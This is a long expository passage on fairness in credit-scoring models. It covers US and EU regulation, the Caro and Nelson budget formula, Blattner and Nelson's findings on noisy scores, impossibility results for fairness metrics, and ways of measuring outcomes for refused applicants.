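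Employment and insurance law have gone further than lending law. Under the federal hiring guidelines of 1978, an employer whose test excluded more of one group had to investigate, where feasible, whether that group's lower scores matched lower job performance. In insurance, price differences count as unfair discrimination if differences in risk don't justify them. Both standards are close to calibration, so a model can meet them without being equally good for every group.

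### The Upstart letter

The CFPB once required a lender to measure predictive accuracy by group. Upstart, an online lender, uses a machine-learning model that considers education as well as credit history. In 2017 it obtained a no-action letter, in which the CFPB agreed not to bring a case against it under ECOA for a limited time. In return, Upstart reported on its applications, its decisions, and whether its model widened access to credit.

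The CFPB issued a new letter in November 2020 with a stricter condition, which required Upstart to test its model, or the variables in it, periodically "for adverse impact and predictive accuracy by group" and give the CFPB the results. The letter set no limit on the gap between groups. It also applied only to Upstart, which had volunteered for it, and it ended in 2022 at Upstart's request. Caro and colleagues therefore overstate its significance a little when they cite it as evidence that the agency already regarded equal quality as a fair lending goal.

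The public argument about Upstart was mostly about outcomes. Critics objected to its use of average SAT scores (a university entrance test) to group colleges. Only 4% of historically Black colleges and universities had averages in the top half of Upstart's groupings. In 2020 three senators, Sherrod Brown, Elizabeth Warren and Kamala Harris, urged the CFPB not to issue such letters under ECOA where Black and brown borrowers would serve as unwilling test subjects. A model can disadvantage Black borrowers in approvals and still predict their repayment more accurately, so the two tests in the letter could have given opposite results.

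### Automated home valuations

Mortgage lenders often use software models to estimate what a house is worth. Six federal agencies adopted a joint rule on these models in 2024, which took effect on 1 October 2025. A lender that uses such a model to make credit decisions about a borrower's main home must have controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with laws against discrimination.

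The rule therefore lists accuracy, testing and discrimination together, which no other US lending rule does, but it doesn't tell lenders to compare errors in, say, Black and white neighbourhoods. A careful lender might do so to show that it complies with the Fair Housing Act. Another could test a random national sample, find small errors on average, and never learn that they were larger in some places. The rule also covers only house prices, which are one of several things a lender needs to predict.

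### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, whoever develops the system. A bank that builds its own model is both the provider and the user. Some simple scorecards may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

A provider must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. It must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups. The technical file, which regulators can inspect, must include both overall accuracy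 and accuracy for those groups.

These provisions amount to a duty to measure and report quality by group, and they are the clearest general duty of that kind for credit models in either jurisdiction. They do not require equal quality, because the Act sets no maximum gap between groups. A provider could disclose that its model had an AUC of 0.86 for one group and 0.80 for another, explain what it had done about the gap, and argue that both levels were appropriate. The relevant groups are those on whom the system is meant to be used, which could include students or the self-employed as well as ethnic minorities.

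The Act lets providers, under strict safeguards, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they need it to detect and correct bias, which is harder to do in the United States. These duties do not apply to credit models yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Singapore's central bank published voluntary fairness principles for financial firms in 2018. They call for firms to validate their models regularly for accuracy and to minimise unintentional bias, but don't mention comparing accuracy between groups.

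### Counting unequal quality as a disparity

Caro and colleagues reviewed US fair lending regulations, settlements and private lawsuits and found that people had almost always relied on disparities in approval rates, interest rates or fees. The regulations were usually worded more broadly. For instance, the housing department's 2013 rule defined a discriminatory effect as a disparate impact on a group of persons, but its example was a difference in denial rates.

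They propose that regulators count differential validity as a disparity too. They would mainly measure it by the gap in true positive rates, though a regulator could use false positive rates or another measure. The three-step test would stay the same, except that a challenger would start by showing that creditworthy people in one group were less likely to get a loan than creditworthy people in another, and any alternative model would have to narrow that gap.

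They argue, in part, that the old approach discourages useful models. Adding bank account or utility bill data may help a lender recognise good borrowers with little credit history, but it can also widen the gap in approval rates, and a lender may drop the idea for fear of regulators. If better predictions for the protected group also counted, the lender could cite them in the model's favour.

The proposal leaves open how big a gap must be to count, and what a lender should do if narrowing one gap widens the other. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, an earlier and longer version of the argument, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) used a simulated lender to show that equal approvals and equal model quality can conflict. They suggested that regulators weigh the two against each other, and Caro and Nelson had already written a formula for doing that.

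### A budget for both kinds of inequality

Under Caro and Nelson's formula, a lender may use a model only if

α × approval gap + β × accuracy gap ≤ A + γ × performance

The approval gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. The accuracy gap is the difference in their true positive rates plus the difference in their true negative rates (the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses). Performance is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate for all applicants. The regulator chooses the weights α, β and γ and the allowance A, and can also ban inputs such as race. The left side measures the disparity between groups that a model produces, and the right side is a limit that rises as the model's overall performance improves.

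To apply the formula to the earlier examples, suppose one lender serves groups A and B and another serves groups A and C. Group B gets approvals equal to group A's but poor predictions. Group C gets predictions as good as group A's but fewer approvals, because fewer of its members would repay. The illustrative values in the formula are α = β = 1, γ = 0.2 and A = 0.

| | Lender serving A and B | Lender serving A and C |
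|---|---|---|
| Approval gap | 0 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.50 | 0 |
| Performance | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| Budget | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Total inequality | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The adverse impact ratio gives the opposite ranking, with a perfect 1 for the first lender and 0.82 for the second. But the result depends heavily on the weights. If the regulator cut β to 0.5, the first lender's total would fall to 0.25 and it would pass. Caro and Nelson give no method for choosing the right weights. They suggest setting A so that lenders who comply with existing rules still pass. That would make the change easier to introduce, but it would also accept whatever inequality those lenders have now.

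The formula can also reward levelling down, or reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off. If the first lender made its predictions for group A as poor as those for group B, both gaps would be zero. Performance would drop to 1.20 and the budget to 0.24, and the lender would pass. It would lose a lot of money on group A, so it would be unlikely to do this if it had a cheaper option. In this example, levelling down stops helping the lender only if γ is at least twice β.

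Caro and Nelson's budget would appeal to lenders mainly because it would tell them, before they use a model, how much accuracy they must give up for a smaller approval gap. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia argues that a challenger's alternative should count even if it reduces the disparity only slightly. Caro and Nelson reply that a lender could then be liable for refusing a model that is barely more equal and much less accurate. Their budget would also flag a variable that merely stands in for race, because such a variable would widen the approval gap without improving performance.

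Caro and Nelson tried the formula on simulated data, building a simple linear model from every possible combination of credit report variables and newer ones such as bank cash flow and payday loan history. Some models that would break a fixed limit on approval gaps passed under the budget because they were more evenly accurate. The simulation shows how the formula works, but not how often real lending data would produce such models. To apply the formula to a real lender, a regulator would also have to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Caro and Nelson suggest looking at those applicants' other loans, or having lenders approve a few of them at random.

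### Objections from discrimination law

Borrowers would struggle to enforce either proposal in court. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and in *Gilmore v. Ally* (2017) a New York federal court wanted evidence that the plaintiff herself had suffered discrimination when she took out her loan, not just evidence of a disparity across the whole group. Statistics can show that scores are noisier for Black applicants without revealing which applicants' scores are too low. Class actions are unattractive too, because ECOA caps punitive damages for a whole class at the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth. Caro and Nelson therefore want regulators to apply the budget in their routine examinations, which would work only if regulators were willing to do so.

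Another objection comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because of the racial gap in scores, and white and Hispanic firefighters sued. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Robert Bartlett and his co-authors read the case as rejecting tests based on a procedure's results. Caro and Nelson answer that the Court objected to the quality of the city's evidence, and expressly allowed employers to consider fairness to all races while designing a test. Their answer seems good for a lender choosing between models before launch, but weaker for one that withdraws a working model after seeing how each group fared.

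In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test screened out more Black candidates for promotion, and the state compensated by favouring Black candidates at the next stage. The Court held that a fair final result didn't excuse the test. A budget that adds up a model's good and bad effects may run into the same problem, since a court could still condemn a single input. Caro and Nelson argue that later decisions have read *Teal* narrowly, and cite one that rejected a woman's challenge to a height requirement because all the applicants for the job were women. Even if they're right, a lender couldn't be sure that passing the formula would protect it, and that assurance was much of the formula's appeal.

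The CFPB's removal of the effects test is a more basic problem for both proposals, because they treat unequal quality as a new kind of disparity within disparate impact law. The CFPB's position is that ECOA doesn't cover unintended effects of any kind, and a gap in error rates produced by a neutral formula is as much an unintended effect as a gap in approvals. Caro and colleagues, writing after the 2025 executive order but before the final rule, suggested that a focus on accuracy might appeal to people who dislike balancing outcomes between groups. It might do so politically, but it wouldn't bring gaps in error rates within ECOA as the CFPB reads it.

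Disparate treatment law doesn't require a model to work equally well for every group. Caro and colleagues' hypothetical lender, which scores one group carefully and tosses coins for the other, would violate ECOA on any reading, because it uses a different method for each group. Real lenders use the same model for everyone, and it works worse for some. Caro and Nelson have a closer example, an imaginary scoring machine that tosses a coin for anyone without a credit history. More people in one protected group lack a history, so more of them get the coin toss, but the machine doesn't use group membership. On the CFPB's reading, using the machine wouldn't violate ECOA's ban on discrimination unless the lender chose it in order to hurt that group.

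If the lawsuits against the CFPB's rule succeed, the effects test may return, but no court has yet applied it to model quality. A future CFPB might do better with a rule that only required lenders to measure and report quality by group. ECOA requires the agency to write regulations that carry out the Act's purposes, so the sentence about creditworthy customers could help justify such a rule, even though that sentence doesn't prohibit anything. Courts would still decide whether the agency had exceeded its authority.

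Mortgage borrowers could try suing under the Fair Housing Act, which still covers disparate impact. They would have to show that the lender's own policy caused the disparity, a requirement the Supreme Court stressed in *Inclusive Communities*. A lender could reply that its model is worse for some groups because the credit bureaus hold less information about them. Whether that defence works depends on how much of the gap comes from the data rather than the lender's choices in building the model.

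## Why do credit models predict less well for some groups?

Some lenders blame credit records for their models' weaker predictions for some groups, and the fullest study of the question largely supports them. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that a widely used US credit score was less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, and that rebuilding the model did almost nothing to narrow the gap.

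### Noise and bias

Scores for a group are noisy if they are too high for some members and too low for others. They are biased if they are wrong in the same direction for the whole group. Suppose 100 people each have a 10% risk of default. A model that estimates 5% for half of them and 15% for the other half is noisy, and one that estimates 15% for all of them is biased.

When a model scores everyone in a group five points too high, a lender that knew about the bias could subtract the five points if the law allowed it. Noise is harder to remove because nobody can tell whose score is too high and whose is too low. A bias that is the same for everyone also leaves the ranking within the group unchanged, so it doesn't affect that group's AUC.

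However, noise in credit scores can look like bias. Some people have very good scores by luck, so people with very good scores default more often than those scores imply. The noisier the score, the closer their default rate will be to the average for their group. If one group has noisier scores and a higher average default rate, people in the two groups with the same score will default at different rates, even if the scores aren't biased. Blattner and Nelson reproduced this pattern in simulations and also saw it in their own data. Bakker and colleagues cite them as finding no calibration bias, but more precisely, Blattner and Nelson found differences that noise alone could explain.

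### Thin files and messy records

A model has little data on someone who has one credit card and has never had another loan. Blattner told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that a single default several years ago may be of little use in predicting the future, yet it can greatly lower the score of someone with little credit history.

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a report from the nonprofit FinRegLab, collects estimates of how many people have little or no credit history. The CFPB estimated that in 2020, 2.7% of US adults had no credit record and another 9.8% had too little history to score, about 32 million people in all. The credit bureau Equifax counted 62 million people with two or fewer accounts in 2022. The CFPB originally estimated that 11% of adults had no record in 2010, but cut this to 5.8% after finding that it had left out some data.

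Among the mortgage applicants Blattner and Nelson studied, the credit score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes prediction harder too. The AUC was 0.82 for people with clean records and 0.72 for people who had once fallen 90 or more days behind.

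### Scarce groups and ill-fitting variables

Developers fit a model by choosing the formula that has the smallest total error on past borrowers. If only a few of those borrowers belong to a group, ignoring a pattern found only in that group adds little to the total error, so the formula will probably miss it. Developers can counter this by giving the group's records more weight.

A single formula can also fit some groups badly, even with plenty of data, if the same fact predicts repayment differently in different groups. Separate models for each group would solve that, but lenders can't lawfully build them by race. Leaving out useful variables can make predictions worse too. Caro and colleagues quote a 1996 Federal Reserve article by Robert Avery and others, who warned that scoring models often left out rent and utility payments, from which lenders can learn a good deal about low-income households.

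### Refusals that leave no record

Lenders have no repayment data on the applicants they refuse, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, found this problem in a set of personal loan applications and concluded that developers need to account for it when both building and testing a model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple fixes do not guarantee fairness when a lender's decisions affect the people it judges later.

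Refusal has a more lasting effect on the applicant. Someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, so the next lender has no more information than the last. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", but they suggest it as a possibility and do not measure it. Its size is uncertain. According to *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, the average white score is 97 points above the average Black score at age 30 and 92 points above it at 60. We would expect the gap to widen if refusals kept adding to it throughout adult life. But these are gaps in average scores, and gaps in accuracy could change differently with age.

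### What Blattner and Nelson measured

Blattner and Nelson linked TransUnion credit files for 50 million people with property records, data on lenders, and a marketing database of names and addresses. They inferred race from names and addresses and put all minority groups into one category. They defined low-income applicants as the bottom 25% by income. They treated a lender's credit check as a mortgage application and counted the applicant as rejected if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters, so the rejected group must include some people who changed their minds.

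For rejected applicants, the study uses a substitute for mortgage default: whether they fell 90 or more days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. About 91% of rejected applicants had another credit product. The substitute is informative but rough. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell behind on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. But about two-thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgage had kept up with their other loans.

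On this measure, the score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a Philadelphia Fed paper that used different credit files, estimates a gap of about 6 percentage points in true positive rates between poorer neighbourhoods and the rest.

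### Is it the data or the model?

If the model were at fault, a better-designed one should narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables from credit files. They then tried giving each group its own model, and reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally. These are the results for XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees:

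| | Non-minority AUC | Minority AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial credit score | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| Separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| Reweighted data | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Machine learning improved predictions for both groups by more than the gap between them, but neither remedy meaningfully narrowed that gap. The separate models also used similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that credit records mean similar things in both groups.

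The training data in these tests included about 84,000 minority applicants, so the tests don't rule out that too little data could be a problem for a small lender, or for a model of a much smaller group such as Native American borrowers. All the models also used only credit files, so the tests cannot show what would happen if developers added rent payments or bank balances.

Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by the thickness of their credit files, their past defaults and whether they had a mortgage. Minority applicants more often had the types of file that are hard to score, and this difference accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap. For low-income applicants, the figure was 53%.

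The rest of the gap was mostly among people with clean records. Among those with thin, clean files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. One possible reason is that some people had defaulted to payday lenders, who do not report to the main bureaus, but adding payday loan data did not narrow the gap. Another is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, which makes a first default harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson have only suggestive evidence for this, but if it is right, part of the gap comes from real uncertainty in people's lives, which fuller credit files would not remove.

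### How much of the approval gap would close?

To find out what noisy scores cost, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender that combines the credit score with everything else it can learn about an applicant. If the lender had only the score, its best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness would be

(h₁ × score + h₀ × group average) ÷ (h₁ + h₀)

h₁ is the precision of the score, or 1 divided by the variance of its noise, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true creditworthiness within the group. They estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. The lender would therefore put 98% of the weight on a non-minority applicant's score but only 87% on a minority applicant's score, with the rest on the group average, so a strong score would help a strong minority applicant less.

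They also had to estimate how much lenders know beyond the credit score. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators examine how well banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more there just before an exam. The extra borrowers are people the banks would otherwise have narrowly refused. If lenders chose at random, these people would default as often as other borrowers. The better the lenders' information, the more their default rate should exceed that of other borrowers. Among these extra borrowers, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted. The estimates are imprecise, but they show no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

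In the model, making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's raised their approval rate from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for non-minority applicants. The gap shrank by nearly half, from 17.1 to 9.1 points. Nearly half of the extra approvals came from fewer mistaken refusals.

For low-income applicants, equal precision raised approvals by only 0.8 points, from 35.7% to 36.5%, leaving almost all of the 17.8-point gap. The rate of mistaken approvals fell from 9.9% to 5.5%, but mistaken refusals rose from 6.2% to 8.6%. Blattner and Nelson claim in their abstract that equal precision would halve the disparities "for disadvantaged groups", which overstates the benefit for low-income applicants. The model also ignores interest rates and assumes the lender knows how noisy each group's scores are. A real lender can see that a file is thin, but it cannot adjust its estimate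 by race.

### Who gains from machine learning?

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictably Unequal?* that a more accurate model can still make a group worse off on average. They compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages, and the machine-learning model was less likely to lower estimated risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others.

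Fuster and colleagues consider two explanations for why a flexible model can disadvantage some groups. It might combine permitted variables in a way that reveals a borrower's race, which they call triangulation, or it might fit the true relationship between borrowers' finances and default more closely. They attribute most of the effect to the closer fit. For example, suppose that default risk is 4% plus x² percentage points, where x is some financial measure. Half of all borrowers have x at −1 or 1, so their true risk is 5%. The other half have x at −2 or 2, so theirs is 8%. A straight-line model estimates 6.5% for everyone. A flexible model estimates both halves correctly, which lowers the first half's estimated risk and raises the second's. A group whose finances vary more widely will have more people at the extremes, so a flexible model will tend to raise its estimated risk.

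In a column for VoxEU, an economics site, Fuster and colleagues report that machine learning helps disadvantaged groups get mortgages but has strongly unequal effects on the interest rates they pay. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's results, because Blattner and Nelson measured how well a model ranks people within each group, while Fuster and colleagues measured whose estimated risk went up or down.

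### Does bank account data help?

Bank records show income, spending and savings, which credit files mostly omit. Zhao and Cochran combined both sources for people who opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and predicted whether they would default over the following year. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the work. Logistic regression, the traditional method for such predictions, adds up weighted variables.

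| | White AUC | Black and Hispanic AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial credit score | 0.8680 | 0.8545 | 0.0135 |
| Logistic regression, credit file | 0.8704 | 0.8459 | 0.0245 |
| Machine learning, credit file | 0.8851 | 0.8709 | 0.0142 |
| Machine learning, credit file and bank data | 0.8863 | 0.8744 | 0.0119 |

Machine learning and bank data together halved the gap relative to the logistic regression. This is weaker evidence against Blattner and Nelson than it seems, because most of the improvement came from machine learning, and the logistic regression was an unusually poor baseline for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Relative to the commercial score, machine learning on credit files left the gap about the same, and bank data narrowed it slightly.

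This is a weak test of bank data, though, because the people it should help most are largely missing. Everyone in the sample had a bank account and had already obtained a loan, and the sample leaned towards people with high scores and incomes. Only about 3,000 people had scores but two or fewer accounts, too few for reliable results. Zhao and Cochran believe the gains would have been larger with more such people, but say they cannot be sure. Bank data alone gave an AUC of 0.799, well below the commercial score's but much better than nothing for someone who has no score.

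### Why doesn't the market fix this?

Lenders lose money on bad predictions, so they have some reason to improve them. In the earlier example, the lender predicted less well for group B and earned less there than in group A, by the profit on 400 good loans per 1,000 applicants. If a good loan earns $200, equally good predictions for group B would be worth $80,000 per 1,000 applicants. Suppose they cost $500,000 to develop. That would be profitable for a lender with 50,000 applicants from group B, which would gain $4 million, but not for one with 2,000, which would gain $160,000.

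Much of the cost of adopting new models or types of data is the same however few people benefit. Zhao and Cochran point out that a lender has to validate them, check them for discrimination, and find a way to give each refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal. Small lenders also have to supervise the vendors who build their models. Large banks and online lenders have moved fastest. American Banker's *How payment leaders can use cash-flow insights to boost lending* attributes the slow spread of lending based on bank records to lenders' hesitancy about new data.

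Lenders also care most about accuracy for the borrowers they earn the most from. Zhao and Cochran give the example of a card company that makes its money from people who carry a balance. It may prefer a model that ranks near-prime borrowers well, even if another model is better overall.

The $80,000 includes only the lender's profit. The lender has no reason to count what creditworthy applicants lose when it refuses them loans, so it may reject a better model that would be worth its cost if those losses were included.

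Competition makes it harder to fill in thin credit files. A lender that lends to people with little credit history bears the losses when they default. When they repay, it reports this to the credit bureaus, where other lenders can see it. A rival can then offer the borrowers who repaid a cheaper loan without having taken the early risk, so the first lender may never earn back what it lost on those who defaulted.

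## Can a model be equally good for every group, and could a regulator tell?

In the earlier examples, groups A and C got equally good predictions but unequal approval rates, because fewer people in group C would repay. More of group C's approved borrowers would also default. When groups repay at different rates, no realistic model can equalize prediction quality, approval rates and default rates all at once, so a regulator has to choose which ones matter. It then has to measure them, but nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, and most lenders outside the mortgage market don't record race.

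### Why the rates cannot all match

The mathematics comes from a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that people with high-risk scores reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Both findings were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk scores are equally predictive for both must have unequal error rates. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

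Her formula, put in terms of lending, is

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

Let p be the share of a group's applicants who would repay, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of approved borrowers who repay, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates. The ratio of approved borrowers who default to those who repay is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Approved repayers make up p × TPR of the group's applicants, so multiplying this share by the ratio gives approved defaulters as a share of the group's applicants. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of applicants who would default, gives the FPR.

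This is true of any model at any cut-off. If two groups have different values of p, they can't also have the same TPR, FPR and PPV, unless the lender approves nobody or every borrower it approves repays.

The figures for groups A and C are:

| | Group A | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, out of 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
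| Default rate among approved borrowers | 5.3% | 12.9% |

To lower group C's default rate to 5.3% while still approving 90% of its repayers, the lender could approve only 30 of the group's 400 defaulters. That is a false positive rate of 7.5%, so the lender would need a much better model for group C than for group A.

Approval rates are no easier to equalise. When two groups have the same error rates, their approval rates differ by the difference in p multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For groups A and C that is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The gap grows as the model improves. A perfect model would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group C, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.75, below the usual warning level of 0.8. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a law review article, calls that threshold a crude test that will often flag the wrong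 practices.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, with no cut-off involved. Suppose a model gives each applicant a probability of repaying, and that it is calibrated in both groups. The average score in each group must then equal p. If repayers score x on average and defaulters score y, then

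p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

For group A this simplifies to y = 4 × (1 − x), and for group C to y = 1.5 × (1 − x). The two groups can have the same average score for repayers and the same average score for defaulters only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' repayment rates are nearly equal.

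The conflict can be mild when the groups repay at similar rates. If 95% of one group and 93% of another would repay, a model with the same error rates as before would approve 86.5% of the first group and 85.1% of the second, and 1.2% and 1.6% of the approved borrowers would default. Few regulators would worry about gaps that small. The choice of metric matters most for products such as subprime credit cards, where many people default and repayment rates can differ widely between groups.

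### Which kind of equality should a regulator choose?

These results mean a regulator could require equal model quality, but not together with equal approvals or equal default rates. If examiners start checking error rates while still checking the adverse impact ratio, some lenders will have to fail one test to pass the other. The regulator would have to say which test takes priority, or weigh them against each other, as in Caro and Nelson's budget.

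There is also an objection to using error rates at all. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that, like default rates among approved borrowers, they depend on each group's mix of risks as well as on the quality of the lender's decisions. Suppose a lender estimates risk correctly from the information it has, and approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. Applicants in two new groups, D and E, all have a risk of either 5% or 30%:

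| | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with 5% risk (approved) | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants with 30% risk (refused) | 200 | 600 |
| True positive rate | 84% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The lender treats people with the same risk identically, yet people who would repay are much less likely to get a loan if they are in group E than in group D. To equalise the true positive rates without changing its decisions for group D, the lender would have to approve about 420 of the 600 riskier applicants in group E while refusing all 200 people with the same risk in group D. Economists call this infra-marginality. Error rates are averages over everyone in a group, while the fairness of a cut-off depends on how the lender treats people close to it.

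In a later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that for almost every pair of risk distributions, the cut-off that produces the best decisions gives the two groups unequal approval rates and unequal false positive rates. They mention a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. That requirement never became law.

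Judging a model by a single error rate can also reward bad prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending from the COMPAS data. Its AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, but it would have detained a much larger share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend than of the white defendants who did not. They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by grouping high-risk and low-risk people together and giving them all the group's average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

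The objection is right about error rates when a lender's information is fixed, but lenders have some control over how much information they have. In group E, 420 of the 600 applicants with an estimated risk of 30% would repay. If better data let the lender recognise some of them, the true positive rate would rise, so the 48% is partly a result of missing information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid Black customers and bases its risk estimates only on ZIP codes. If Black and white people in the same ZIP code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can apply one cut-off to everyone and still refuse nearly all Black applicants.

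Some common alternatives to error rates would miss this. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) recommends comparing outcomes for people near the cut-off rather than group averages. This is a good way to detect whether a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, but the ZIP code bank would pass because its borrowers near the cut-off default equally often regardless of race.

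A regulator could avoid much of the problem by comparing two models on the same applicants. If one model approves more of group E's repayers than the other does, without approving more of its defaulters, it is better for group E whatever the group's mix of risks. This comparison can show that a lender could do better, but not that its model is equally good for every group. AUC by group is a reasonable supplement. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard it as an imperfect but arguably sensible measure because it adjusts for differences in repayment rates, and in the example it differs by only 0.03 between groups D and E.

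### The applicants nobody lent to

Regulators like approval rates partly because they can calculate them without repayment data. They need that data to calculate true positive rates, but if they looked only at people the lender had approved, they would get 100% for every group, because the lender approved all of them.

Suppose a regulator knows that 720 approved borrowers repaid in group A and 640 in group B, but not how many of the 240 applicants refused in each group would have repaid. If none would have, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all would have, it is 75% in group A and 73% in group B. The share who would have repaid could also differ between the groups, so the regulator can't tell which group has the higher rate.

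Lenders often fill the gap with reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* describes as imputing outcomes for refused applicants. This often means assuming that they would have behaved like approved borrowers with similar records. That assumption is least safe for people whose records contain the least information, which is where a regulator would be looking for a problem. Caro and Nelson propose three ways of getting real evidence.

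One way to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid is to look at their other loans. Someone who was turned down for a credit card may have a student loan, and credit bureaus record whether they keep up with it. Blattner and Nelson did this for mortgage applicants. The method requires only that average default rates on one loan are a known guide to average default rates on the other. But Caro and Nelson note that borrowers default more often on credit cards than on car loans, so a lender whose refused applicants mostly have credit cards would look better at refusing the right people than one whose refused applicants mostly have car loans. If groups hold different kinds of loan, the same problem could create a false gap in model quality between them at a single lender, or hide a real one.

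Another method is to look at competing lenders. If a rival gave a refused applicant the same kind of loan and the borrower repaid, the first lender probably made a mistake. Caro and Nelson like the incentives, since rivals could expose each other's errors by lending to each other's refused applicants. They accept that the estimates would be biased, but expect the bias to be similar for every lender in a market. It is less likely to be similar for every group, because most lenders use the same credit files. A creditworthy person with a thin file may be refused everywhere, and then no rival's loan would reveal the mistake. This method could therefore understate wrongful refusals most for the groups that credit files describe worst.

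The most reliable method is a lottery, in which regulators would require lenders to approve at random a few applicants they would otherwise refuse and see who repays. Caro and Nelson suggest that, to protect these borrowers, lenders shouldn't report their defaults to credit bureaus or pursue the debts. If borrowers found out, some would be less careful about repaying, which could distort the result. Caro and Nelson say many lenders already run their own randomised tests.

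A lottery could be fairly small. Suppose the lender has many thousands of applicants like those in groups A and B, and approves 100 randomly chosen refused applicants from each group. About 33 would repay in group A and 67 in group B, give or take 9. Together with the lender's data on approved borrowers, these results would put the true positive rate between 88% and 93% in group A and between 78% and 82% in group B. The ranges don't overlap, so 200 loans would be enough to reveal a 10-point gap, though about 100 of them would default. Detecting smaller gaps would take many more loans.

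*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) gives some evidence of how much defaults rise when a lender doesn't use a model. It used data from Kreditech, a German company that made very small consumer loans and had lent to some customers without scoring them. Those customers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of the people it accepted in the usual way. A lottery among refused applicants would have an even higher default rate, since Kreditech's unscored customers included people its model would have approved.

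### Guessing who is in which group

Kumar and colleagues report that in 2003 the Federal Reserve rejected a proposal to lift Regulation B's ban on asking about race outside mortgage lending. One reason was that lenders might use the data to discriminate. The other was that the data would be hard to trust or compare, because only some lenders would collect it, and they would use different methods.

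Regulators have instead inferred race, as in the Ally case, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an applicant's neighbourhood contains 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. A Black person is then twice as likely as a white person to live there, so BISG gives a probability of two in three that the applicant is Black.

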